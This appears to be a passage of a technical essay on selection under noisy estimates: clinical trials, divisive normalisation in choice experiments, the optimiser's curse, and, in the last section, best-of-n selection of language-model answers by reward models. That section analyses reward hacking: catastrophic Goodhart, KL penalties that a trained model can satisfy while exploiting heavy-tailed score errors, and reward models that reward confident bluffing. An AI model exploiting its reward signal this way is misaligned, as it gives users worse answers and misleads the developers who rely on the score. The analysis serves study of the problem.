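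Kawato and Sakaguchi count the losses of the trial's own patients when they look for the best sample size in a population of fixed size. With two treatments and normal errors, they prove that a trial with more than a third of the population always has a larger total loss than one with exactly a third. Any smaller size could be best, depending on how large the gap between the treatments is relative to the variation in outcomes. The best trial is smaller when this gap is relatively wide, because a few patients are then enough to identify the better treatment.

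## Choice experiments: scores that depend on the other options

In a clinical trial, the average for one treatment does not depend on how well the other works. But someone choosing a snack may judge each one against the others on the shelf. Improving one snack then changes the scores of all of them, and we can no longer assume that improving every snack equally raises the value of the one chosen.

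This may happen because the brain divides each option's value by the total value on offer, a hypothesis called divisive normalisation. The idea comes from research on the senses. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, describe the same computation in areas from the retina to the cortex, where it helps vision adapt to contrast. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward Value-Based Gain Control*, had already found neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex that encode the value of an eye movement relative to the alternatives.

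If random noise is added after the division, more valuable alternatives make the other options harder to tell apart. Two snacks worth 3 and 2 have 60 and 40 percent of their combined value. Adding a third snack worth 5 lowers their shares to 30 and 20 percent, which halves the difference while the noise stays the same. Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013), in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, therefore predict that the size and composition of the choice set can make people less likely to choose the better option.

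Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, use Gumbel noise of scale 1 for the random part. In the notation used here, a common version of their score is

s_i = K u_i / (a + Σ_j u_j) + ε_i

where K sets the strength of the signal relative to the noise and a is a constant. This is softmax selection with a noise scale that grows with the total:

τ = (a + Σ_j u_j) / K

Steverson and colleagues prove that such a chooser can be rational. Someone who weighs expected value against the effort of choosing less randomly would make the same choices if doing so takes more effort in some choice sets than in others.

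### An equal improvement that lowers achieved value

Suppose there are ten options, one worth 10 and nine worth 0. Let K be ln 9 and a be zero, so that each score is ln 9 times the option's share of total quality, plus the noise. The best option's share is 1, so its odds are 9 to 1 against any single rival. Its odds are even against all nine rivals together, so V is 5.

Adding 1 to the value of every option makes the best worth 11 and the other nine worth 1 each, so their shares of the total, 20, are 0.55 and 0.05. The difference in shares falls from 1 to 0.5, and the odds of choosing the best option over any one rival fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The chooser now picks the best option with probability 3/(3 + 9), or one quarter, and V is 3.5.

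With fixed noise, the same improvement would have raised V from 5 to 6. The table below compares the two cases, with the fixed noise scale set to match the starting point.

| Gain for every option | Chance of picking the best, relative scores | V, relative scores | V, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.75 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 19% | 3.88 | 7.00 |
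| 3 | 16% | 4.61 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 15% | 5.47 | 9.00 |

Adding one point to each of ten options doubles their total from 10 to 20, which doubles τ from 4.55 to 9.10. The best option still leads the rest by 10 points, but that gap is now much harder to detect.

With a at zero, one can calculate when a small equal gain does harm. For each point added to every option, V changes at the rate

1 − Var_p(u) / (τ ū)

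where ū is the average quality of the options and Var_p(u) is the variance of quality across the chooser's picks. At the start of the example the variance is 25 and τū is 4.55, so V falls by about 4.5 points per point of improvement. The danger is greatest when most of the options are poor and one is much better. With only two options, V always rises under this formula, because each shared point adds at most 0.45 points to the expected loss.

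If the quality of every option rises by the same proportion, the shares don't change, so the probabilities stay the same and V rises by that proportion.

The ten options and the noise level are invented. The example shows that improving every option equally could be harmful when scores are relative, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

### How a third option affects the other two

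Most experiments on divisive normalisation test a simpler prediction, that a better third option moves the odds between the other two closer to even. Under softmax selection with fixed noise, a third option would leave those odds unchanged.

Researchers therefore measure relative accuracy, which is the share of choices going to the best option among those that went to either of the best two. In the following table, the best two options are worth 10 and 8. The fixed noise scale is 1, and K is 18, so the two models make the same predictions when the third option is worth nothing.

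| Value of third option | Relative accuracy, fixed noise | Relative accuracy, relative scores | V, fixed noise | V, relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 9.76 | 9.76 |
| 3 | 88% | 85% | 9.76 | 9.68 |
| 6 | 88% | 82% | 9.70 | 9.49 |
| 8 | 88% | 80% | 9.57 | 9.33 |

Absolute accuracy, the share of all choices that go to the best option, would not distinguish between the models. Even with fixed noise, it drops from 88 to 79 percent because some people pick the third option.

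Relative accuracy is also a poor guide to achieved value. If the noise in the relative scores were nine times as large, raising the third option's value from 0 to 8 would lower relative accuracy from 56 to 54 percent but raise V from 7.70 to 8.74. V would rise because people would often pick the third option by mistake, and it would now be worth 8 instead of 0.

### The snack experiment and its replication

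Louie, Khaw and Glimcher tested the prediction on people choosing among three snacks, and ran another experiment with two monkeys. They reported that both species' choices depended on the other options and were consistent with normalisation. They sorted the people's choices into five groups by the value of the third snack relative to the average of the other two. As this relative value rose, choices became less sensitive to the difference between the best two snacks, except in the group where it was highest.

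Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, using materials from Louie and a preregistered plan. Their main analysis covered 102 people. They measured how much each participant valued each snack with an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. They also tracked eye movements in a version with 37 people.

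Neither experiment showed the effect. In one comparison, participants picked the better of the top two snacks 70.8 percent of the time when the third snack was valuable and 70.2 percent when it was not. The difference is small, opposite to the prediction, and could easily be due to chance. With another way of dividing the snacks into valuable and less valuable, the figures were 70.3 and 70.4 percent.

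In the eye-tracking experiment, the data were 158 times as likely if the third snack had no effect as if it had one. The normalisation model explained choices significantly better than a simpler model without normalisation for only 2 of the 37 participants.

The failed replication seems to have had enough participants. Gluth and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which people did normalise values, and their main comparison detected the effect in 85 percent of the simulations. That rate depends on how strong they assumed normalisation to be, so they could have missed a much weaker effect.

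They also found a problem with measuring the third snack's value relative to the other two. Suppose the third snack is worth $1. If that is 80 percent of the average of the best two, their values add up to $2.50, and since each is worth more than $1, they differ by less than 50 cents. If it is only 40 percent of the average, they can differ by almost $3. Choices therefore tend to be harder when the relative value is high, which lowers accuracy even without normalisation. In simulations without normalisation, comparing high and low relative values produced a false positive more than 27 percent of the time. A regression that also includes the values of the best two snacks avoids this problem, and it showed no effect either.

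Pooling all the participants can produce another false result. One person in the replication valued all but two of the possible third snacks at zero and picked the best snack 95 percent of the time. Including that person in a pooled analysis made it look as if worthless third options improved accuracy. Gluth and colleagues think similar artefacts could be present in the original data, but do not show this. At Louie's request they ran several further analyses, and none supported normalisation.

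The original group disputed the conclusion in *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives* (Webb, Glimcher and Louie, 2020), and the replication team responded. In a commentary on the replication, Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020) called the new data valuable but considered it an open question whether people evaluate options relative to their context. FORRT's replication atlas lists only this replication of the 2013 study and records it as failed.

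### Attention and attributes

Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018), in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, propose that a valuable third option attracts attention, leaving less for the other two. People decide more slowly and pick the third option more often, but the odds between the other two stay the same. In the eye-tracking experiment, the value of the third snack affected how much people looked at it, which fits this account. Attention could still lower the value of the option chosen by drawing people to an inferior one, though it would not make them worse at choosing between the best two.

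Other researchers have reported the opposite of the normalisation effect. In these studies, people choose between two gambles that differ in the size and probability of a reward, while a third gamble is visible but can't be chosen. Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, describe reports that a better third gamble makes the other two easier to tell apart, especially when their expected values are close. Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp had tried to replicate one such result but found effects in the opposite direction, mostly on absolute accuracy.

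Both effects may exist. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) finds both in data from three sites. *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style of integrating choice attributes* (2024) combines five datasets with 144 participants and finds no effect on average, but links differences in the effect between people to how they combine reward size and probability. Opposing effects can therefore cancel out in the average. This explanation applies less easily to the snack experiments, where participants did not have to combine two displayed numbers.

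Studies of learning have given normalisation little support. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative in human value-learning* (2025), people learned what the options were worth and then chose among them. In both experiments, the value of the third option had no significant effect on the odds between the other two. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) concludes that dividing by the total is not a good account of how people represent learned values. It notes that evidence for such division is scarce in the brain's valuation areas, though the parietal cortex may still work this way.

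Some evidence points the other way. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) links the harmful effect of a third option to part of the parietal cortex, but reports little consensus on whether such options make decisions better or worse. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025), people choosing among three snacks were more consistent with their own ratings when the worst snack was rated further below the second best. This fits normalisation, but also attention and several other theories. If consistency means picking the highest-rated of all three, ordinary softmax selection predicts this result as well.

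The evidence so far does not support a general rule that a better third option makes people worse at choosing between the other two. A small effect is still possible, as is a larger one in some people or tasks. The experiments vary one option at a time and measure accuracy, so none of them tests whether improving every option equally lowers the value of the one chosen.

The answer may depend partly on where the noise enters. If it arises before the brain divides by the total, the division shrinks the errors along with the differences, and the same option wins as would win without the division. In the example with ten options, an equal gain of one point would then raise V by exactly one. Glimcher's group, the Neuroeconomics Lab, has since examined this distinction in *Early versus late noise differentially enhances or degrades context-dependent choice* (2025).

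A score that depends on the other options can also be more accurate than one that does not. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) discusses a choice between an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15. The two are worth almost the same on average, and adding a worse gamble makes people more likely to choose whichever of the two beats it on both chance and prize. In one experiment, about 20 percent of choices followed this pattern.

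Psychologists have often considered this irrational, since the added gamble is not worth choosing. But suppose people can calculate expected values only roughly, and can also compare prizes and probabilities directly, with some error. Then seeing that one gamble has both a larger prize and a higher probability of winning than another is further evidence that it is good. Howes and colleagues show that a chooser who uses both kinds of evidence achieves a higher expected value than one who uses only the rough calculation, and shows the same preference reversals as people.

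## Choosing projects by estimated value: the optimiser's curse and unequal errors

A company that can fund only one of several projects might estimate the value of each and pick the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the company should expect this project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

In the simplest example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A company that picks the project with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. This overestimate, called the optimiser's curse, grows with the number of projects, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten.

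Shared errors reduce the curse. Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is as likely to be one point too high as one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the winning estimate is half a point too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the winning estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there.

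### Disappointment without a worse choice

If all three projects are equally good, the company is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice, because the other two were worth no more. The optimiser's curse is the chosen project's average shortfall from its own estimate, while the expected loss is its average shortfall from the best project available.

The proof of the curse shows how the two are related. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. The winner's score is at least as high as the best project's score, and the best project's true quality is at least as high as the winner's. The winner's score must therefore overstate its quality by at least as much as the best project's score does, and the best project's error averages zero. Keeping track of the differences gives

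average disappointment = expected loss + average lead of the winner's score over the best project's score

The lead is never negative, so the expected loss cannot exceed the average disappointment. This limit is useful because a company can measure disappointment by comparing old estimates with results, but it rarely learns what the rejected projects would have been worth. If its estimates are unbiased and its chosen projects fall short of them by $3 million on average, choosing better among the same projects could gain the company at most $3 million per decision on average.

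Smith and Winkler also simulated three projects worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. The table gives the disappointment from their 2007 correction, which fixed an error in the original simulation, and adds the expected loss.

| Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 83% | 0.26 |
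| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Suppose the best project stays the same while the other two improve until they match it. As Δ shrinks from 3 to 0.8, V falls by 0.28 and disappointment rises by 0.56. As Δ shrinks further to zero, V recovers completely, but disappointment keeps rising.

If every candidate improves and the errors stay the same, every score rises, so the average winning score cannot fall. That average equals V plus the average disappointment, so if V falls, the average disappointment must grow by at least as much. Disappointment can also grow without a fall in V.

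### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as uncertain evidence. Before seeing them, the company describes what it expects projects of this kind to be worth (the prior) and how large the errors in its estimates tend to be. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each project's expected true quality given the estimates (the posterior mean), and picks the project with the highest posterior mean.

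If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ₀, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

m + k(s_i − m), where k = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

The factor k is between 0 and 1, so every estimate moves towards the prior mean, and noisier estimates move further. *How much do you believe your results*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of projects whose quality and measurement error vary equally, which makes k one half. If the company compares three such projects, with a prior mean of zero and both standard deviations equal to 1, the winner's score averages 1.20 and its true quality averages 0.60, so halving the score removes the disappointment on average.

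A project's posterior mean is its average true quality across all cases in which the company would see the same estimates. So if the company uses only those estimates to pick a project, the true quality of its pick will equal the posterior mean on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this and shows that picking the highest posterior mean never gives a lower average true quality than picking the highest score.

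Both results hold only if the prior matches how true qualities vary. If the company's prior is too wide, it shrinks the estimates too little and some disappointment remains. The company can instead estimate the prior mean partly from the projects, which moves each estimate towards a mixture of the original expectation and the average estimate.

Statisticians also disagree about whether the remedy needs a separate correction for selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a longstanding view that it does not, because the posterior mean already takes the data into account, but cautions that the posterior mean may not account for how the data were selected. For example, if a manager forwards only the most promising estimates, the company has to allow for that in its calculation.

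The posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the estimate if the prior and the error are both symmetric with a single peak, but it may not with other priors. Suppose that projects are worth either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and that the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A project with an estimate of 9 is then almost certainly worth 10, so Bayes' rule moves the estimate from 9 to nearly 10, further from the prior mean of 5. Even with such a prior, Bayes' rule lowers the winning estimate on average whenever unbiased estimates produce a curse, because otherwise the disappointment would remain.

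*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a method that also removes the disappointment but needs no prior. It uses one set of data to pick a candidate and an independent set to predict that candidate's value. The selection doesn't use the second estimate, so that estimate is still right on average. However, the choice gets worse because it uses less data. In the earlier trial with 50 patients per treatment, picking the treatment with the better average gave a V of 9.76 when the treatments were worth 10.1 and 8.5. Using half the patients to choose and half to predict removes the disappointment but lowers V to 9.64.

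### When weak candidates have much larger errors

In the examples so far, every estimate had an error of the same size. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with unequal errors. Five actions are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, with an error standard deviation of 100.

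The highest score among the five good actions is about 12 on average. A bad action can beat that with an error above about 32, a third of a standard deviation. At least one of the five bad actions usually has such an error, so the selector picks a bad action 90 percent of the time. The winning score averages about 99, so the disappointment is also very large, but here the choice itself is bad, with V at −17.1 compared with −5 for picking at random.

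The number of noisy actions matters. With one action of each kind, the choice depends on the difference between the two errors, so it makes no difference which estimate is noisier. The selector picks the bad action 38 percent of the time, and V is −1.5, better than a coin toss would give. With five bad actions, the selector in effect compares the most favourable of five very large errors with a nearly fixed score.

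Suppose the five bad actions improve from −20 to −10. The selector picks one of them 93 percent of the time instead of 90, but each is worth 10 points more, so V rises from −17.1 to −8.6. The improvement helps because the selector was already picking these actions most of the time. A low V is therefore not evidence that improving the weak candidates would lower V further.

Improving the bad actions slightly lowers V only if they are worth less than about −87. If they start at −300, the selector rarely picks one, and V is 8.6. Raising them to −87 lowers V by 55 points, to −46.5. The drop is this large because the noisy actions have large errors, and a gain of a few points for all ten actions would not make up for it.

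### Top performers who are not the best

A selector may not know in advance whose results are unreliable. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) examines what very high performance reveals about ability in such cases. One of its models is a game of 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. Each result makes the same result more likely in the next round. Players differ in skill and in how strongly each round depends on the one before.

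According to a popular account by The Doctor Will See You Now, the results cover five million players, and the researchers knew each player's skill and dependence because the game assigned both at random. The players were evidently simulated. Those just below the top were often more skilled than those at the top.

A version with two kinds of player shows why. Skilled players succeed in each round with probability 0.9, regardless of earlier results. Streaky players are less skilled and succeed in the first round with probability 0.5. In each later round, they repeat their last result 95 percent of the time and otherwise succeed with probability 0.5.

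| Successes in 50 rounds | Chance for a skilled player | Chance for a streaky player | Share of such players who are skilled, if both kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18.5% | 1.3% | 93% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 14.5% | 3% |

A streaky player who succeeds early often keeps succeeding, so a perfect record is much more likely to come from a long streak than from skill. An employer who hires a perfect scorer from a large pool gets an average skill of 0.51, compared with 0.70 for a random player.

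Improving the weak candidates helps here, as it did with the ten actions. If the streaky players' skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even more of the perfect scorers are streaky, but the average skill of the player hired rises from 0.51 to 0.61.

Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* applies the finding to decisions about whom to copy and whom to reward. Denrell and Fang (2010) had already published a similar result about forecasters in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, where they used a model and experimental data to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a sign of poor forecasting ability.

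### Whether Bayesian correction prevents the fall

Bayesian correction solves the problem in the ten-action example. Suppose the selector is given the typical size of each action's error, but not which actions are good. It uses a normal prior with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which match the ten true qualities. The factor k is then 0.98 for the reliable estimates and 0.02 for the noisy ones.

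The best-looking reliable action has a posterior mean of about 12. To match it, a noisy action would need a score of about 770, almost eight standard deviations above its true quality. The selector therefore almost always picks a good action, and V rises from −17 to 10. If the employer applied the same correction, they would prefer 45 successes to a perfect record.

Arbital warns that the remedy depends on having the correct prior and error sizes, and that a search over very many options is likely to find any large mistakes in them. If the selector wrongly treats all ten estimates as equally reliable, it shrinks them all by the same proportion, so their order stays the same and V is −17 again.

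A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong summary of Smith and Winkler's paper, remarked that the correction can reverse the order of two options if the one with the higher estimate is less certain, but that it usually doesn't change which option is chosen.

This always holds under two conditions. First, the candidates must be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores, the selector has no reason to expect any candidate to be better than another. Second, their errors must be independent and follow the same log-concave distribution, such as a normal or Gumbel distribution. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upward.

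To see why, suppose candidate A scores higher than candidate B, and that one has a high true quality and the other a low one, but we don't know which. Exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the better candidate before we see the scores. With log-concave errors, the observed scores are at least as probable if A is better as if B is. This holds for every pair of qualities, so A's posterior mean is at least as high as B's, and the selector can do no better than pick the highest score.

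When errors are not log-concave, a very high score can be weaker evidence of quality than a moderately high one. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 and a fixed amount of luck added to its performance. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed, but when luck followed a Cauchy distribution, the share rose at first and then fell back towards one half.

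Bayes' rule explains the decline. If luck follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, a firm with a performance of 1.6 has a 72 percent chance of being skilled, but one with a performance of 10 has only a 55 percent chance. A Bayesian selector would prefer the first firm, so here the correction does change the choice.

When errors are normal and equal in size, shrinkage does not prevent the fall in V. In the trial with 50 patients per treatment, V fell from 9.99 to 9.76 when the treatments improved from 10 and 4 to 10.1 and 8.5. If doctors do not know beforehand which treatment is likely to be better, shrinkage moves both averages towards the same value by the same proportion. The doctors expect less from the winner, but they adopt the same treatment as they would without shrinkage.

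Picking the treatment with the better trial average is optimal here, so after the improvement no rule that treats the two treatments alike can achieve more than 9.76. Such a rule could avoid a fall only by doing worse before the improvement, achieving at most 9.76 when 9.99 was possible.

Prior knowledge about the individual candidates can remove the fall. Suppose that earlier research leads doctors to expect the treatments' actual values, both before and after the improvement, with a standard deviation of σ₀ around each expectation. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in each trial average, they adopt the treatment they expected to be worse only if its average leads by more than

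(σ² / σ₀²) × (difference between the two expectations)

In this trial σ² is 2. If σ₀ is 1, the weaker treatment needs a lead of 3.2 points after the improvement, which happens less than 1 percent of the time, and V rises from 10.00 to 10.09. If σ₀ is 4, a lead of 0.2 is enough, and V falls from 10.00 to 9.81. V falls unless σ₀ is below about 1.5, so the doctors' prior knowledge has to be almost as precise as a trial average, whose error has a standard deviation of 1.4.

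Prior knowledge can also be wrong. If doctors expect the weaker treatment to be better, shrinkage gives it a head start. If this head start is the same before and after the improvement, it can make V fall further, as the patients' biased reports did in the earlier trial example.

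## Choosing AI outputs by reward model: Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n different answers to the same question, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The second model is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer.

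The reward model's score is a proxy for true quality, and the number of candidate answers, n, can be in the thousands. With that many candidates, the winning answer's error is often extreme, so the tail of the error distribution matters much more than it does in a choice between two treatments.

### Regressional Goodhart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mildest version, regressional Goodhart, requires nothing more than noise. Suppose that the true quality u of a model's answers is normal with mean m, and that the reward model adds an independent normal error ε with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then the posterior mean from the previous section,

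m + k(s − m), where k = Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(ε))

The formula follows from the remainder u − m − k(s − m). Its covariance with the score is Var(u) − k(Var(u) + Var(ε)), which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the formula also holds approximately for errors with other distributions if those errors stay within narrow limits.

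If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 16 scores is on average 2.50 points above the mean, and the true quality of that answer is on average 1.25 points above the mean. With 1,000 answers, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, so the chosen answer still gets better as the number of answers grows.

Regressional Goodhart does not tell us what happens to the achieved value V when the answers themselves improve.

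### From sixteen answers to a million

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which eight are worth 10 and eight are worth 0, and the reward model's errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1. A weak answer almost never wins, so V is 10.00. If a better model raises the strong answers to 10.1 and the weak ones to 8, a weak answer wins 11 percent of the time, and V falls to 9.87.

Since the numbers of strong and weak answers are equal, the result is the same as for one of each. V falls more if strong answers are rare. With one strong answer and 15 weak ones, the same improvement lowers V from 9.99 to 8.74.

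Now let n grow while half of the answers remain strong. To win among very many answers, an answer needs a very high score. Let t be the error that would lift a weak answer to that score. A strong answer is better by the gap Δ, so an error of t − Δ is enough for it. If T(x) is the probability that an error exceeds x, the odds that the winner is strong are roughly

(number of strong answers / number of weak answers) × T(t − Δ) / T(t)

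As n grows, the first factor stays the same and t rises, so the result depends on how the ratio of the two tail probabilities changes.

For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the ratio is roughly exp((tΔ − Δ²/2)/σ²), which grows without limit as t increases. The ratio also grows without limit for any error whose tail shrinks faster than every exponential. With enough answers, the one chosen is almost always strong, and the expected loss falls toward zero.

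If the errors have an exponential tail, the ratio is exp(Δ/τ) at any height. Gumbel errors have this kind of tail, so generating more answers of the same kinds does not make the choice more reliable.

If the tail shrinks as a power of the distance, so that T(t) is proportional to t^(−α), the ratio is (t/(t − Δ))^α. This tends to 1 as t grows, because a lead of a few points makes little difference when errors are in the hundreds. Selection then becomes random, and V approaches the average true quality, which rises with every improvement.

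The table gives V before and after the improvement that raises the values from 10 and 0 to 10.1 and 8. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 2, which gives the same V for 16 answers as the Gumbel errors do. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tail probability shrinks only with the square of the distance from the center.

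| Number of answers | Normal errors | Gumbel errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.00 to 9.87 | 10.00 to 9.87 | 9.75 to 9.69 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 to 10.05 | 10.00 to 9.87 | 7.40 to 9.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 to 10.09 | 10.00 to 9.87 | 5.09 to 9.05 |

The improvement lowers V for all three kinds of error with 16 answers, but only for Gumbel errors with 1,000. By then, normal errors have become too small relative to the gap of 2.1 to cause many mistakes. With heavy-tailed errors, the selector already chose a worthless answer 26 percent of the time before the improvement, so raising the value of those answers to 8 helps a great deal.

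When errors are normal, some improvements can still do harm, but the possible harm shrinks as the number of answers, n, grows. For large n, the largest error is distributed roughly like a Gumbel error with scale σ/√(2 ln n). With a million answers and σ = 2, this scale is just under 0.4, so with equal shares the expected loss cannot exceed about 0.1.

With two candidates, heavy tails prevented the fall only if they were so heavy that the errors had no mean, as with Cauchy errors. The heavy-tailed errors in the table do have a mean. With many candidates, the boundary between errors that prevent the fall and errors that don't moves from the Cauchy distribution to the exponential.

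### Limit theorems for independent errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a selector that picks at random among all answers scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. Two of its theorems correspond to the light and heavy tails above, but allow true quality to follow a whole distribution instead of taking two values. Both assume that error and quality are independent.

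For light tails, Theorem 6 requires that T(t + 1)/T(t), the reciprocal of the tail ratio for a gap of 1, tend to zero. If quality also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected answer grows without limit.

For heavy tails, Theorem 5 requires that the error be subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high value. A large sum then almost always comes from one large error. Quality must have a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Expected quality then returns to the average of all answers, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

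An exponential tail satisfies neither condition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out an example with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential errors. Once the threshold exceeds 1, raising it further changes nothing. The expected quality stays at

1/(1 − exp(−1/τ)) − τ

where τ is the mean error. With τ = 0.1, this is 0.90. It is also the value that softmax selection would achieve among a great many answers spread evenly over the same range.

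El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the error follows a power law, with a density that shrinks as x^(−β) and β above 3, expected quality first rises with the threshold and then falls back to its unselected level. Among the selected answers, the better ones tend to have lower scores. For example, if β is 3.5 and the threshold is 10, an answer worth 0 passes only if its error exceeds 10. Such errors average 16.7, so its score does too. An answer worth 1 needs an error above 9, and such errors average 15, so its score averages 16. The worse answer scores higher on average because it needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the minimum error, the more the errors above it exceed it on average.

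Heavy-tailed errors do less damage if true quality has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers tends to 1. A very high score is then more likely to result from exceptional quality than from a large error.

Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart. In the example with half of the answers worth 10, half worth 0 and heavy-tailed errors, suppose the reward model never gives a score above 5. With a million answers, the selector picks at random among the answers that score 5. Almost all the strong answers do, but only 2 percent of the worthless ones do, so V is 9.81 instead of 5.09.

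However, the cap also makes improvement harmful again. When the answers improve to 10.1 and 8, nearly all of them reach the cap of 5, and V falls from 9.81 to 9.07. Without a cap, the same improvement raised V from 5.09 to 9.05. A higher cap would suit the improved answers better, so a developer would have to adjust the cap as the answers improve.

Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on training the language model itself to earn high scores, rather than choosing among its answers. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved. They hope that a model close to the original will not exploit errors in the score.

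With heavy-tailed scores, this may not work. Suppose the trained model produces answers scoring above a very high t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the original. These rare answers add about c or more to its average score. Its divergence from the original is only about (c/t) ln(1/T(t)), where T is now the tail of the original model's scores. For a heavy tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows. The model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score while remaining almost identical to the original. If quality has a light tail, average quality also barely changes.

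The same trick fails with normal scores, because ln(1/T(t)) grows with the square of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors are independent of quality, best-of-n does at least as well on average as picking an answer at random. Raising an answer's quality raises its score and leaves the other scores unchanged, so better answers are at least as likely to be chosen as worse ones. The heavy-tailed errors above bring V down to the average but not below it.

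This guarantee no longer holds if the size or direction of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a simple example in which quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers of quality between −1 and 1 with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2, and it scores all other answers perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail.

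About one answer in 800 scores above 6 because of an error, but only one in a billion has a true quality above 6. Selecting for very high scores therefore finds mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues give zero as the limit of expected quality. The limit should be 1, because better answers need smaller errors to reach a high score, and smaller errors are more likely. Kwa and colleagues are still right that quality stops rising even though the errors are light-tailed.

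In Theorem 6, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse answers. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two forms of dependence in detail. In one, quality and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a very high threshold m on the score, expected quality is approximately

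m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, the fraction is the factor k from regressional Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error (a > b), which makes the fraction always positive. In this case, which they call benign, quality keeps rising with the threshold even though the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers tends to zero.

The assumption matters because the fraction, which is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score, can be negative when a is smaller than b. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a loss of a quarter point in quality. A reward model that scores confident bluffing well above careful answers might behave like this. But the score would then be misleading even for two answers, so a developer could discover the problem without choosing among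 many answers.

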